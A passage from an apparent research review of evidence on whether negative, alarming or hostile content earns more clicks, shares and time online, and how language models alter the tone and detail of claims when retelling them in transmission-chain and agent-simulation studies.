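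They built a simulation with the same number of users, giving each one the follower count and activity level of a real person. Every six simulated hours, some of the users became active and either wrote a new tweet or retweeted an old one. The chance that they would pick a given tweet $x$ to retweet was

$$P(x) \propto \frac{F_x^{\,a} \, T_x^{\,d} \, M_x^{\,c}}{\text{age}_x^{\,g}}$$

Here $F$ is the number of retweets the tweet already has, $T$ is its author's follower count and $M$ is how attractive its content is. The exponents control how much each factor matters, and a factor with an exponent of zero has no effect. Youngblood and colleagues ran the simulation 500,000 times with different exponents, looking for values that would make retweets as unevenly distributed as they were in the real data.

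Their best estimate for $c$, the exponent on content, was about 4.6. A tweet with an attractiveness of 2 was therefore about 24 times ($2^{4.6}$) as likely to be retweeted as an average tweet, which has an attractiveness of 1. Follower counts and earlier retweets seemed to matter much less, though the estimates for both were very uncertain.

$M$ is a random number that the simulation assigns to each tweet, with no connection to any real words, so this result isn't strong evidence for negativity bias. It suggests that something about the tweets themselves made a few spread much further than the rest. That could have been negativity, but also jokes, videos or fresh accusations.

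The evidence about negativity comes from a separate analysis of the real tweets, which used software to score their language from very negative to very positive. Tweets that were one standard deviation more negative got roughly 4% to 6% more retweets (the paper's text and table disagree slightly). Tweets with an image or video got about 52% more, and those one standard deviation longer got about 48% more. So content seems to have mattered a great deal, but negative wording explains only a little of its effect.

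When the users added comments to other people's tweets, the comments tended to be less negative than the tweets themselves, whereas the retellings in the laboratory chains became more negative. Perhaps people who already agree that an election was stolen feel no need to make it sound worse.

Pröllochs and colleagues studied 126,301 rumour cascades on Twitter, where a cascade is a tweet together with all its retweets. The cascades covered 2,448 rumours on many topics, with politics the largest. True rumours spread further when the language around them was more negative, but false rumours spread further when it was more positive. Youngblood and colleagues call this finding puzzling. Compared with the pattern for true rumours, one standard deviation of extra positivity went with 61% more users for false ones. Because true rumours spread less when the language was more positive, the increase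 among false rumours alone must be smaller than 61%.

This result appears to count against the idea that alarming falsehoods spread best, but the researchers measured the language of the replies rather than of the rumours. A false rumour that the police are about to arrest an unpopular politician could count as positive if enough people reply to celebrate. The scores also agreed poorly with human readers (a correlation of 0.11). The software that Youngblood and colleagues used has reached 0.88 on social media posts, though in a different test. These rumours, too, came from fact-checking sites.

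The emotional words in replies are more useful for telling alarm from hostility. Relative to true rumours, false ones spread further when the replies contained more angry words and fewer fearful ones. If false rumours spread mainly by frightening people, we should see the opposite pattern. I wouldn't put much weight on a word count of replies, but this one fits anger at somebody better than fear of something.

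### Praise for one's own side

A study of four Spanish national elections between 2015 and 2019 seems to contradict the popular claim. In *In-party love spreads more efficiently than out-party hate in online communities*, Martin-Gutierrez, Robles Morales and colleagues (2024) defined a user's efficiency as the number of retweets they received divided by the number of tweets they posted. Someone who gets 100 retweets from two tweets has an efficiency of 50, and someone who needs 200 tweets to get them has an efficiency of 0.5.

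They then placed users on a left-to-right scale based on whom the users retweeted, and looked for combinations of political position and efficiency that were more common than chance would predict. Finally, they read tweets from a random sample of users in each group and noted which parties the users supported or attacked. Users with high efficiency mostly praised their own parties. In the 2019 elections, groups with very low efficiency appeared, and their members often attacked other parties as well as supporting their own.

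Dolan (2024), in *What spreads more efficiently on Twitter*, reports this as showing that tweets attacking other parties tended to get fewer retweets. The study didn't quite show that, because it compared users rather than individual tweets, and its measure of efficiency doesn't adjust for how many followers a user has. For example, a party leader with a million followers might thank her volunteers and get 2,000 retweets, while a student with fifty followers insults the prime minister and gets one. By this measure, praise would look 2,000 times as efficient as hostility, even though the leader might have got 4,000 retweets by insulting the prime minister. Martin-Gutierrez told Dolan that the researchers could not tell whether positive messages make users popular or popular users post more positive messages.

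One exception was the highly retweeted group on the right, where attacks on the Socialist party were prominent in the April 2019 election. By November, after another election campaign, that group had mostly gone back to praising its own parties. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues write that highly efficient groups emerge only when hostility is absent, but that claim is too strong given their own results. They acknowledge that other groups might have received few retweets because they supported radical parties, not because they were hostile.

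The best evidence on individual messages comes from the United States. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by news outlets and members of Congress. In each post, they counted words referring to the author's own political side, words referring to the other side, and words expressing positive or negative emotion. They estimated how much each additional word of each kind changed the number of shares or retweets, adjusting for factors such as the account's follower count.

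The table gives the ranges across liberal and conservative accounts on both platforms.

| Each additional word | News outlets | Members of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the other side | 29% to 57% more | 58% to 180% more |
| Refers to own side | no change to 37% more | 25% fewer to 20% more |
| Expresses negative emotion | 2% fewer to 8% more | 12% to 45% more |

Negative words usually increased sharing, but mentioning opponents increased it much more. The estimated effect of negative words already accounts for mentions of opponents, so negative language does seem to have some general advantage. The exception was conservative outlets on Facebook, where negative words slightly reduced sharing and mentions of conservatives had about the same effect as mentions of liberals. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* compares the same two explanations using news articles.

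A post can mention opponents without attacking them, however. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet simply announced that President Trump had been impeached, major news that people would have shared widely whatever they felt about him. Posts that name famous politicians tend to be about important events, so some of the effect may come from the importance of the events. But posts that mentioned opponents also got far more "angry" reactions, which suggests that hostility was at least part of the attraction. Most of the posts were ordinary news and political messaging, so the results don't show whether the same is true of rumours.

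The Spanish and American results may conflict less than they appear to. Praise might do well during a campaign, when supporters are trying to rally each other, and the Spanish data came only from campaigns. Spain also had five main parties, so an attack on one didn't automatically help the attacker's own. But where the results do conflict, the American study deserves more weight on which messages spread, because it compared messages and adjusted for audience size.

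### Bad news in general or bad news about opponents

Whether people believe a rumour also depends on whom it is about. In *Electoral Consequences of Political Rumors*, a telephone survey of 600 Americans just after the 2008 presidential election, people were more willing to believe negative rumours about the other party's candidate than about their own party's. A general readiness to believe bad news can't explain that difference, because the rumours about both candidates were negative. The survey measured belief, though, and people can pass on rumours they don't believe.

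I think the target of a political rumour matters more than whether it is good or bad news, although people also have a smaller preference for bad news. I can't be sure, because none of these studies compares good and bad rumours about both sides while holding their importance and plausibility constant. Many successful rumours are also both bad news and hostile to the other side. *The Rumor Mill and the Propaganda Machine* describes the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, in 2024. It began with a woman who sincerely passed on what she had heard about an acquaintance's cat, and her neighbours took it as a warning. It then went viral among people whose own pets were not at risk, including Trump supporters who already had negative views of immigration. Their interest is easier to explain by hostility than by fear, although some of them may have worried that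 the same thing would happen in their own towns.

The difference matters for a system trained on engagement. If the town in the earlier example, where two of sixty taps had too much lead, were about to elect a mayor, the news site's model could write three headlines. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of readers who would pass each one on if they cared only about bad news or only about hurting the other side.

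| Headline | Bad news: all readers | Hostility: mayor's supporters | Hostility: rivals' supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lead in our water: is your family drinking it?" | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| "Mayor let lead into family taps" | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| "Mayor's rivals whip up panic over two taps" | 1% | 4% | 1% |

If readers prefer bad news simply because it is bad, a generally alarming headline will get the most engagement from all of them, whatever their politics. A model trained for engagement will learn to write that headline, and data on how readers vote will not improve its results.

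If readers prefer to hurt their opponents, the result depends on what information the system has about them. Suppose that 60% of readers support the mayor's rivals. A model that has to write one headline for the whole town will produce the attack on the mayor, which favours the majority, because an average of 2.8% of readers will share it, against 2.2% for the attack on the rivals and 2% for the general alarm. A system that predicts what each reader will share, as many feeds do, can get 4% from both sides by showing each an attack on the other. With more headlines to choose from, it might also find threats that appeal to the mayor's supporters, such as a claim that his rivals would sell off the water company.

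Someone who measured only the average alarm about the water could miss this completely, because one group would see more alarm than the test results justify, the other would see less, and the two could cancel out. The reassuring headline could also do harm, because the two households with lead in their water will get it if they support the mayor.

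## What clicks, shares and reactions reward

The invented examples so far have counted either clicks or shares, but platforms record much more, and one reader's response can look good on some measures and bad on others. Suppose a resident sees the headline "Lead in our water: is your family drinking it?" in her feed. She clicks on it, finds within forty seconds that her street isn't on the list, and decides not to share the article because it would frighten her mother. She leaves a comment complaining about the headline, then returns to the site the next day for the retest results. Her response will count as a success for the headline in a system trained on clicks, comments or return visits, but as a failure in one trained on shares.

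A click shows that a reader wanted to know what was behind a headline, and a share shows that she was willing to put the article in front of other people. The author of a post can see reactions (such as Facebook's "angry" and "love" buttons) and comments, and usually other users can too. Time spent is how long the reader kept a page or feed open, and return visits show whether she came back. Normally only the company sees her clicks, time spent and return visits, so she has little reason to worry about how they make her look.

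### Clicks on headlines

The best evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, an American news site that became famous for clickbait in the early 2010s. Its editors commonly wrote 25 headlines for a story and tested the most promising ones by showing them to visitors at random. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, which covered 53,699 headlines, 205 million displays and 2.8 million clicks.

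The researchers used a standard word list to count the positive and negative words in each headline, and divided each count by the headline's length. They then modelled $\theta_{ij}$, the probability that a visitor would click on headline $j$ for story $i$, as

$$\log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}} = \alpha + \alpha_i + \beta_1\,\text{Positive}_{ij} + \beta_2\,\text{Negative}_{ij} + \text{controls}$$

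The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a click. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for some stories being more popular than others, whatever their headlines. The controls are the headline's length, how hard it is to read and how long Upworthy had been running tests.

In a headline of average length (about fifteen words), each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click-through rate was only 1.39%, so if 10,000 people see a typical headline, an extra negative word will raise the number of clicks from 139 to about 142.

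The effect is small, but the importance of the news can't explain it, because all the headlines in a test led to the same story. Upworthy randomised which headline each visitor saw, but editors chose the wording. An editor who made a headline more negative may also have made it more specific or mysterious, and visitors may have been responding to that.

### Sadness, anger and fear

Robertson and colleagues also predicted that words associated with anger, fear and sadness would each increase clicks, but only sadness did. Headlines that scored one standard deviation higher for sadness had 0.7% higher odds of a click, while those that scored one standard deviation higher for fear had 0.7% lower odds. Anger had no clear effect, though the data couldn't rule out a small one.

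Fear is the closest of these emotions to alarm. The results on emotions suggest that a system trained on clicks would be more likely to learn to write sad headlines than frightening ones, though the result on negative words alone might suggest that it would learn to frighten people.

One of Upworthy's tests illustrates the difference. The winning headline, "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" (typo in the original), had a click-through rate of 1.10%. Another headline for the same story, with the phrase "Something Incredibly Troubling About The World We Live In", had a rate of 0.66%. Each contains one negative word from the word list, but only the losing headline sounds like a warning. A single test proves nothing, though, and the winning headline also makes the reader wonder what "she" was picking.

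The finding about fear is much less secure than the finding about negative words. When Robertson and colleagues asked people to rate headlines for fear, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.29 with the word-list scores, so the two share less than a tenth of their variation. A word list would find nothing openly frightening in "Lead in our water: is your family drinking it?" but would count "fears" in the reassuring headline "Residents' fears about water prove groundless".

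The way they calculated the scores also makes the result harder to interpret. They divided the number of fear words in a headline by the number of words for any emotion, and left out headlines with no emotional words. A higher fear score therefore means a lower share for other emotions. Since the model already included anger, joy and sadness, the result mainly compares fear with the remaining emotions on the list, which were trust, surprise, anticipation and disgust. Frightening headlines might get fewer clicks than surprising ones but still get more than flat ones like "Two of 60 taps exceed lead limit". The comparison with flat headlines matters most for excess alarm, but we can't make it from this analysis.

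To settle this, people would have to rate how alarming each headline is compared with its story. The Upworthy tests would suit this well because the headlines vary while the story stays the same.

### How well negativity predicts the winner

Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) used the same archive in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*. They compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair for the same story with the same image, to see which features the winners had. Negative words again helped. If two headlines were alike except that one had a negative word, that one had about a 54% chance of winning, according to the study's model. Positive words had no statistically significant effect, so the penalty for positive words that Robertson and colleagues found is less certain than the reward for negative ones.

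Some pronouns mattered at least as much as negative words. By the same calculation, a headline with "I" or "my" had about a 56% chance of beating one without, and a headline with "she" or "his" had about a 55% chance. A language model trained on Upworthy's tests could therefore get more clicks by writing about individual people, without becoming more negative.

Even with all eleven features, including length and reading difficulty, the model picked the winning headline only 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its best result was 58.3%, for one of the groups of pairs with larger differences in click-through rate. Most of what makes people click on one headline rather than another must come from things these features don't capture, such as what the headline says.

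The archive has a flaw that could have undermined both studies. Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive, reports that a caching fault probably interfered with the randomisation between June 2013 and January 2014. The site may have shown all visitors the same headline for a while, then switched them all to the next one, so a headline could win because of the time of day. Both teams repeated their work without the 22% of tests that may have been affected and got almost identical results.

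It is unclear how closely Upworthy resembles other sites. It called itself a positive news outlet, so its visitors may have liked bad news less than most people do. But its editors wrote in an unusual style and tested only their favourite headlines. If they discarded the most frightening ones, nobody knows how those would have done.

### Shares on social media

*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect. It covers 95,282 articles that the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *New York Post* published between 2019 and 2021. The researchers called an article negative if its emotional words were negative on average, and counted the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to it. Negative articles got 98% more shares on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter, or 91% more overall. The Twitter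 figure rose to 61% when the researchers included retweets.

The 91% figure for shares and Upworthy's 2.3% for clicks measure different things, so they don't show that negativity matters forty times as much for shares as for clicks. Upworthy's figure is the effect of one word in a headline when the story stays the same. The figure for shares compares whole articles about different events, which may differ in importance as well as tone.

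Watson and colleagues adjusted for each article's date, length and complexity of language. Negative articles still got more shares when they also adjusted for broad topic. But a topic such as "local news" can include both a flood and a flower show, so this adjustment can't fully separate the effect of negativity from the effect of the event being reported. The study is observational, and the true effect of negativity could be much smaller than 91%.

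The number of shares an article gets also depends on how many people read it. Suppose that 100,000 people read a cheerful article, 190,000 read a gloomy one, and 1% of readers share each. The gloomy article will get 90% more shares (1,900 compared with 1,000), even though readers were equally willing to share both. A system that learns from total shares would favour the gloomy article, but training on shares per reader would reward both equally.

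On Facebook, the size of the effect ranged from 30% to 150% depending on the newspaper, and it was larger for the two right-leaning papers (122% together) than for the two left-leaning ones (70%). The effect appeared fairly consistently for world news, local news, politics and articles about family and home. For sport, the results went in both directions, perhaps because the same result is a defeat for one team and a victory for the other.

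The results for political articles are consistent with other research on hostility to opponents. In seven of the eight combinations of newspaper and platform, negativity increased sharing more when an article was mainly about the other side's politicians, although the difference was statistically reliable in only five. Watson and colleagues defined the other side by the newspaper's politics, not by the politics of the people who shared the article.

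### Evidence that people share good news more

An older study, *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011), found the opposite pattern in the *New York Times*, where positive articles were more likely than negative ones to reach the newspaper's most-emailed list. The study covered 6,956 articles that appeared on the home page between August and November 2008, about 20% of which made the list. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long each article had spent in prominent places on the home page, and for how interesting, surprising and useful it was.

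The particular emotions mattered too. Readers rated a sample of 2,566 articles for how much anger, anxiety, sadness and awe they evoked. Articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to make the list, and sad articles were less likely. Berger and Milkman explain this by arousal, which is high in awe, anger and anxiety but low in sadness. Experiments in which they varied the emotion directly supported this explanation.

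So even where good news does better overall, alarming news can still do well. Two of the articles that scored highest for anxiety were "For Stocks, Worst Single-Day Drop in Two Decades" and "Home Prices Seem Far from Bottom". Both came out during the financial crisis and seem to have been proportionate to the facts. People who emailed them to relatives may simply have been passing on a useful warning.

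The *New York Times* is also one of the four newspapers in the later study, where its negative articles got more shares on both Facebook and Twitter, so the choice of newspaper alone can't explain the disagreement. The two studies are more than a decade apart and measured negativity differently, and only Berger and Milkman adjusted for the home page. The audience may also matter. When Berger and Milkman asked readers whom they had last shared an article with, 82% named a friend or relative. People may be less willing to send a grim article to someone close to them than to post it to hundreds of followers.

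Watson and colleagues' review of earlier research gives more examples on both sides, some of them from outside the English-speaking world:

- For Dutch news articles, Trilling, Tolochko and Burscher found that positivity predicted sharing on Facebook and Twitter better than negativity did.
- For political articles from Mexican news sites, de León and Trilling found that negativity increased sharing.
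- For Facebook posts by Albanian and Kosovan news media during election campaigns, Camaj, Çela and Rexha found that negative posts got fewer shares, reactions and comments.
- For more than 4,400 Facebook posts by American and British news sources, Jung and colleagues found that positive or negative wording made no significant difference to sharing.

These studies used different methods, so they can't show that Mexicans and Albanians differ in their taste for bad news. But they make it hard to argue that people everywhere share negative news more. The study of American and British newspapers deserves more weight than any one of them because it is larger, but it has the same basic weakness of comparing articles about different events.

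### Private clicks and public shares

Sadness increased clicks but reduced how often people emailed articles. The pattern was reversed for fear and anxiety, with fear words reducing clicks and anxiety increasing emailing.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that clicks and shares differ because clicking is private and sharing is public. Clicks reflect what people want to read, while shares also reflect what they want others to think of them and which group they want to be seen to belong to. For example, someone might happily read a sad story about a stranger's divorce but see no reason to send it to anyone, yet share a warning about a contaminated well without much wanting to read about it.

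This explanation is plausible, but it could account for people sharing either more bad news or less, so neither result is strong evidence for it. Berger and Milkman also use self-presentation to explain why people share good news, since most of us would prefer to be known for cheering our friends up. The same motive could make people share warnings to look well informed, or attacks on politicians to look loyal.

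Part of the reversal might also come from how the two studies measured emotion. The study of clicks counted emotional words in headlines, while the study of emails asked people how whole articles made them feel. A headline can contain the word "afraid" without making anyone anxious.

A better test would show the same headlines to the same people and vary only whether anyone else would find out what they chose. If the private and public choices still differed, the audience would be the likely cause.

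### Reactions and comments

Reactions seem to measure feeling more directly than clicks or shares, because people choose a button with an emotion on it, but what a system learns from them depends on whether the platform adds them together. If a story about lead gets 300 "angry" reactions and a story about a rescued dog gets 300 "love" reactions, a system that learns from the total will treat the stories as equally good. A system that gives extra weight to one button will learn to provoke that emotion. The evidence on whether negative news gets more reactions in total is limited and mixed. Heidenreich and colleagues found that negative news about EU politics got more reactions on Facebook, the opposite of the Albanian and Kosovan result.

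Comments are even harder to interpret, since people comment to agree, argue, correct mistakes and ask questions. Stieglitz and Dang-Xuan found that Facebook users were more likely to comment on politicians' posts that contained negative emotional words. But Heidenreich and colleagues found no increase in comments on negative news.

An experiment gives better evidence on whether people want to read the comments. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) showed social media posts to 4,120 people and varied how many of the posts were toxic (roughly, rude or disrespectful). People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing extra.

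The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in future. They found some evidence that people wanted more for reading a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but swearing made no difference. So a hateful post can apparently make people curious enough to open the comments even though they would rather not have seen it.

### Time spent on the platform

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether unpleasant posts keep people on a platform in an experiment with 742 people who agreed to install a browser extension. For six weeks the extension hid toxic text from about half of them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which removed around 7% of the posts, comments and replies they would have seen. Those people spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, a drop of about 1.3 minutes a day. The effects on engagement were smaller on Twitter and smallest on YouTube.

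They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. So they had moved some of their social media time to sites where the extension didn't work. This would worry a company that wanted to clean up its own feed, because doing so might send users to a competitor.

One weakness is that the comparison group lost no posts, so people in the other group may have left Facebook sooner just because they had less to read. The researchers reply that other experiments have changed people's feeds without reducing their time, and that their own results on opening comments point in the same direction. A third group that lost the same number of harmless posts would have tested this more directly.

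Other experiments have moved hostile posts instead of hiding them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,256 users of X for a week, pushing hostile political posts down some people's feeds and adding more to others'. People who saw fewer of these posts felt less angry and less sad while scrolling. In this early version of the paper, time spent, reposts and likes did not change significantly.

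In the version of the study that *Science* later published, people with the calmer feeds spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. But ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see.

That last detail shows that the choice of measure can affect which feed a system favours. Suppose someone sees 100 posts in her ordinary feed and likes 5 of them, but in a calmer feed would see 80 and like an average of 4.4. The calmer feed would reduce her total likes by 12% but raise her likes per post from 5% to 5.5%. A system trained to increase total likes would therefore show her the ordinary, more hostile feed, while one trained to increase likes per post would show her the calmer one.

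The longest and largest of these experiments had mixed results. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the feeds of desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Their 9,386 participants either kept their normal feeds or got one of five alternatives, which promoted, for example, compassionate posts, news from reliable sources and posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the alternatives reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes.

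These alternatives did much more than remove negative posts, so the results don't isolate the effect of negativity. One of them added news, which is often negative. But the increase on X shows that a platform's usual feed isn't necessarily the one that keeps people there longest. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on a simulated feed in which moving anti-democratic posts down made no significant difference to how long people stayed.

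These experiments tested hostility, not alarm. A filter for toxic language would let through a polite but false message that the whole town's water is poisonous, but might block a rude reply pointing out that fifty-eight of the sixty taps were clean. The experiments therefore don't show whether frightening posts hold people's attention in the same way as hostile ones.

There is less evidence about video. Stray and colleagues say that toxic content gets more engagement, citing a 2025 study by Biswas, Sabet and Lin of political TikTok videos during the 2024 US election. The extension that reduced time on Facebook also ran on YouTube, but it could only hide text, so it removed comments, not videos.

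A trial with 664 participants suggests that reducing engagement isn't always good for users. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding toxic posts for six weeks worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect. People who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds also felt lonelier, possibly because many of those posts came from friends or from people who shared their politics. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear allegiance favoured the user's own party. People may stay for a hostile post because they want to keep up with whoever wrote it, rather than because they like bad news.

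### Return visits

A headline can attract more clicks today but reduce them in the long run by driving readers away. Suppose a site gets 10,000 visitors a day and 2% of them click on a typical headline, giving 200 clicks. If alarming headlines raise the rate to 2.2%, the site will get 220 clicks a day at first, but only 187 if 15% of the visitors eventually stop coming. A test that compares two headlines on the same afternoon would still favour the alarming one, because it leaves out the people who have already stopped visiting.

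Upworthy's history is consistent with this. Its click-through rates fell steeply over the period of the tests, far more than negative words ever raised them. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the site's style worked best while it was new. The decline might have had other causes, though, and nobody knows whether more cheerful headlines would have kept their appeal longer.

Piccardi and colleagues counted how many times a day people opened X and found no significant difference between the groups. That is some evidence about return visits, but a week is a short time to give up a habit, especially for people who agreed to use the site every day for a study. People who already avoid the news because it upsets them are also unlikely to volunteer.

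The table sets out what the evidence supports for each measure.

| Signal | Who can usually see it | Effect of negative or hostile content | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Only the company | Slightly more clicks for negative words; more for sadness, fewer for fear | Strong for negative words on one site, weak for alarm |
| Shares on social media | Followers or the public | Many more shares in the largest study; no effect or fewer shares in some others | Moderate, because the studies are observational |
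| Emailed articles | The recipient | Fewer for negative articles overall, but more for anger and anxiety | Moderate, from one newspaper in 2008 |
| Reactions | The author and usually other users | More in some studies, fewer in others | Weak |
| Comments | The author and usually other users | More people open the comments on toxic posts; mixed results for writing them | Moderate for opening, weak for writing |
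| Time spent | Only the company | Less time on Facebook without toxic posts; mixed results elsewhere | Moderate for hostility, none for alarm |
| Return visits | Only the company | No clear effect within a week | Weak |

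## How language models retell alarming claims without engagement training

Suppose the news site's headline model exaggerates the danger in 35% of its headlines about water tests before it is trained on clicks, and in 40% after a year of that training. The clicks then explain only five of the 40 percentage points. Someone who measured only the later rate could mistakenly blame the clicks for all of it.

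A language model could easily favour alarming claims before any engagement training, because it learned to write from human text, and people who retell a story from memory tend to keep the bad news.

### ChatGPT and the stories from the human experiments

The most direct evidence comes from Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They preregistered their predictions, then gave ChatGPT the texts from five earlier experiments with people and asked it to shorten each one, adding that "if necessary you can omit some information". ChatGPT then shortened its own summary under the same instruction, and shortened the result once more, so each chain had three steps. They ran five chains for each experiment.

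Coders checked which pieces of information from the original each summary kept. If a story has 20 bad details and 20 good ones, and a summary keeps eight of the bad and six of the good, it scores 40% for bad details and 30% for good ones. The table shows the average gap between the two scores in each experiment.

| Text | What ChatGPT kept more of | Compared with | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
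| A couple's dinner party | Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 |
| A flight to Australia | Bad events | Good events | 12 |
| A student's day | Social information, such as an affair | Non-social information | 32 |
| Reports on consumer products | Dangers | Other drawbacks and neutral facts | 52 |
| Two creation myths | Negative, social or biologically strange details | Other details | 8 |

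The flight story also contained ambiguous events, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted these events negatively, as people had. In the product reports, ChatGPT favoured drawbacks that weren't dangerous over neutral facts by only 7 points, so its strong preference was for danger rather than bad news in general.

All five results went in the same direction as the human ones. Their sizes aren't directly comparable, because the original studies used different statistics.

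The 52-point gap is less worrying than it looks. As in the human version of the experiment, the product reports came with a request to help a friend who wanted to buy the product, and a warning is useful to such a friend. The result shows that ChatGPT gave priority to danger, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT exaggerated it.

The comparison of good and bad events also used only one story. Because all five chains came from the same model and the same story, they amount to little more than one observation. They show that ChatGPT would probably treat this story the same way again, but they are weak evidence about other stories.

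The model dates from January 2023, which is very old for a language model. Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected later models to keep most of these biases because developers have little reason to consider a preference for threats harmful. The newer chain experiments used different texts and instructions, so they test that prediction only indirectly.

### Human text and assistant training

Acerbi and Stubbersfield think ChatGPT got its biases from its training text. For centuries, people have remembered and repeated certain kinds of story more than others, so those stories are common in the books and websites that models learn from.

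Developers then give most models assistant training, which rewards answers that people rate as helpful, polite and harmless. This should counter a preference for alarming claims by making answers more positive and cautious. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT this way by 2023, so the preference can persist after such training.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested how much the task affects the way a text changes as models pass it on. They ran chains of 50 steps on 20 human texts with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. In some chains, the model was told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. In others, it was told to write a new text inspired by the one it received, or to continue that text. Software scored how positive each text was, from −1 to 1.

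To describe the drift, they fitted a line relating a text's positivity after 50 steps, $y_{50}$, to its positivity at the start, $y_0$:

$$y_{50} = a + s\,y_0$$

If every further 50 steps have the same effect, and $s$ is between −1 and 1, all texts eventually approach

$$y^* = \frac{a}{1-s}$$

For example, if $a$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.4, texts settle at 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.1 after the first 50 steps and 0.34 after the next 50. A single resting point doesn't describe every model well, though. The Llama models' texts split into two clusters.

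Rephrasing largely preserved the tone of the original texts, while the two freer tasks led to more positive text. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because the freer tasks let the models choose what to add, whereas ChatGPT had to choose what to leave out. A model might well keep the dangers when it shortens a text and add cheerful material when it extends one, though nobody seems to have tested both with the same model and stories.

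It is less clear that assistant training causes the cheerfulness. When Perez and colleagues compared two models with versions that hadn't had this training, they found no clear difference in positivity. They suggest that developers may already have filtered unpleasant material out of the training text.

### Longer chains with a newer model

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Flash to run 100 chains of 100 steps for each starting text. At each step, the model received a text and had to share the important parts with another AI agent.

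One text was an invented news article about a city renovating its libraries. It began with 195 words and 26 tracked details, and ended with about 50 words and nine details. The name of the city always survived. Half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase" about the budget, disappeared after one step, and percentages lasted only one to three steps. So a model relaying a risk may well keep the place and the problem but leave out how likely the problem is.

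Losing hedges doesn't always make a text more alarming. In another test, ten texts made the same claims about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence. They started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a confidence scale from 0 to 10, and all ended up close to 4.4. Tentative warnings became more definite and overconfident ones became milder, so a reader at the end of the chain could hardly tell which had started out with better support.

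The emotion of the retold posts depended heavily on the audience. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. After 100 steps, 96% of the versions of the anxious post were still mainly anxious. When they then asked the model to share the text with a human reader, only 27% of the new versions were mainly anxious, and 55% were mainly hopeful.

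That is a striking change for one instruction, and Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model equates helping people with being positive. But unlike lead in the water, a new job gives a writer something to be hopeful about. There was also only one post for each emotion, so we can't assume that the model would turn a safety warning into good news, which would be dangerous.

Gemini seems to have moved many texts towards a neutral tone, whether they started out positive or negative. For example, when the researchers varied the strength of emotion in a mostly happy post about a new job, all five versions became less positive, and one became slightly negative.

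Giving a model a character to play can matter more than any of this. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote ten news articles 30 times in the role of each of 21 people or organisations. Another model then tried to answer ten factual questions from each rewrite. A crime story averaged the most wrong or missing answers, at 4.2. Across all the articles, rewrites in the role of a young parent averaged 5.5 wrong or missing answers, while those in the role of neutral news agencies and experts averaged fewer than two.

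The researchers call an average loss of more than three answers "propaganda", but a missing answer may just mean the text left something out. The sensationalist news agency lost fewer facts than the young parent, so the score is a poor measure of alarm.

### AI agents that choose what to share

Passing on a rumour usually involves deciding to share it as well as retelling it. In the simulations so far, models have shared rumours rather cautiously.

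Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, connected 128 copies of GPT-3.5, another old model, in a network. They gave each copy a personality and showed it real news reports from the Philippines. The copies were more likely to share reports of peaceful protests than reports of violent attacks. But their personalities mattered much more, with one group of personalities sharing news about 5% of the time and the other about 82%.

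In another simulation, *MOSAIC* (2025), AI agents consistently engaged more with true news than with false news. One proposed explanation is that models pass over claims they have little confidence in, and that their training discourages them from spreading anything uncertain or harmful. This would hold back false rumours, but also true ones that nobody has confirmed yet. Agents like these might have ignored the Flint residents' early complaints about their water.

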